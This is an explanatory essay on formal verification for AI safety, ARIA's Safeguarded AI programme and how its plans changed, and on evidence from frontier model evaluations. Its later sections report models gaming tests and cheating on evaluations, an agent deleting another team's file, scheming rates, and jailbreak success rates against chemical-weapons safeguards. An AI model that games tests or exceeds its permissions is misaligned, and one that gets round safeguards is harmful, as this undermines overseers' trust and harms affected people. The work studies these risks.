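Some researchers want a mathematical guarantee about an advanced system's effects on the world. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed this in 2024 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, summarises its three parts. A world model describes how the environment responds to the AI's outputs, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier checks the outputs against both. Let $W$ be the set of ways in which the world might behave according to the model. In the strictest version, the system carries out an output $a$ only if the verifier has proved that

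$$\forall w \in W: \; \mathrm{Safe}(w, a)$$

The AI's own inputs do not appear in this formula, so the guarantee would hold whatever the AI had read, and nobody would need to decide which inputs are meaningful. The difficulty is instead in $W$, which has to include how the real world behaves.

Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification won't prove an AI system safe in the physical world, because proofs apply to systems of symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to derive them. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had verified the onboard software but not the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

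Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. To prove that a sequence is harmless, one would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body of 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The simulation of a body would also need detailed data about it, and a multi-year project at Google had mapped only a millionth of a human brain. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat models.

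The defenders reply that a world model has to be sound but not exact, so it can give a range for a quantity as long as the true value lies within it. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, they suggest rejecting every sequence that might encode a protein that could help the virus enter a human cell. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies. They add that a proof can set an upper limit on a probability instead of establishing certainty, and that it only needs to cover a short period if a simple backup controller can always return the system to a safe state.

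The reply answers the demand for a complete simulation, but its example also illustrates Dickson's worry. Dickson mentions that someone could also cause harm by inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with a gene-editing tool, which a check on whether viruses can enter cells would not cover. The whole input domain can serve as an over-approximation of the meaningful images because engineers know exactly which pixel arrays are possible. They have no such list of the ways a DNA sequence can cause harm, so they cannot be sure that even a cautious model covers them all.

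The two sides disagree less about language. The defence of the proposal concedes that the approach is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety. It recommends the approach for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains. So neither side offers a proof of the main claim about the web agent.

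Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental and not just practical. One argument is that even simplified forms of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. However, such results concern the hardest cases, and engineers can choose a component design that is easy to verify.

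That is the argument for applying proofs to small designed components instead of to the AI or the world. Koomullil takes this position for language models, and proves only that the conventional programs around a model meet their specifications. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, cites a programme by the American defence research agency DARPA in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

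### How the proponents revised their plans

The largest test of the idea in these sources is a £59 million programme that Dalrymple initially directed at ARIA, a British research funding agency. The programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

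In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained why the programme had cancelled a plan to spend £18 million on a team that would train specialised AI to use its verification tools. General models had improved faster than expected, and Dalrymple now thought they would acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme put the money into the tools instead. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

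The programme then dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk models openly. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, added in the May 2026 revised plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that AI agents write and prove correct.

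These reasons concern politics and the speed of AI progress, so the change does not show that Dickson was right about world models. Energy, transport and medical devices are still listed as later applications, but the programme now puts most of its effort into areas where critics and supporters agree that proofs work.

A firewall is also a good subject for a guarantee over all inputs. Its inputs are data packets, and an attacker might send malformed ones. Unlike static given to a digit classifier, a malformed packet has a correct treatment, which is to discard it. Dalrymple adds that an AI writing a program has much less room to cheat if the program must come with a proof for all cases than if it only has to pass tests. The AI can still exploit a specification that leaves something out. Ammann therefore expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes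 over the proofs, and wants tools that help people check them.

### What developers and outside testers report

Most of the evidence that companies publish about frontier models is of a different kind. Developers describe their tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* treats these as implicit arguments about risk. It cites a 2025 result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, who reported that a training method reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. In a safety case, the remaining scheming is residual risk that someone has to accept. The reported rate also covers only the situations the researchers tested, so it belongs in the first row of the table of claims.

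Most public safety data come from the developers' own evaluations, as InternetUA notes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened in December 2026, offers an outside source. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent asked to free up space in a shared store that deleted a large file another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

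Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan wrote. All the models face the same scenarios, so the figures are good evidence that some cheat far more than others. They are weaker evidence of how often a model will cheat for a particular customer. An average of 0.8% could mean that Astra cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A customer whose work resembled only that scenario would then see a rate of 20%. An average of 4.1% is compatible with cheating every time in one scenario. The figures don't put an upper limit on the rate for work unlike any of the 25 scenarios.

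A similar problem would arise if a model never cheated in the 25 scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real tasks, which they are not, this result could not rule out that the model cheats in up to 11% of all kinds of task.

Testers may also miss some cheating. They usually rely on people or other language models to spot it, and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers both unreliable. Efroni instead plants opportunities to cheat and has a program detect when a model takes them, though testers can plant opportunities only for the kinds of cheating they think of.

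AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all the capability evaluations run by the institute, a British government body. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. In a safety case, this error is cautious if the developer is arguing that the model is too weak to be dangerous, but it makes the evidence look stronger than it is if the developer is arguing that the model does its job reliably.

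Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. The rate is 1.4% for Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 49 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers differ greatly in skill. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each.
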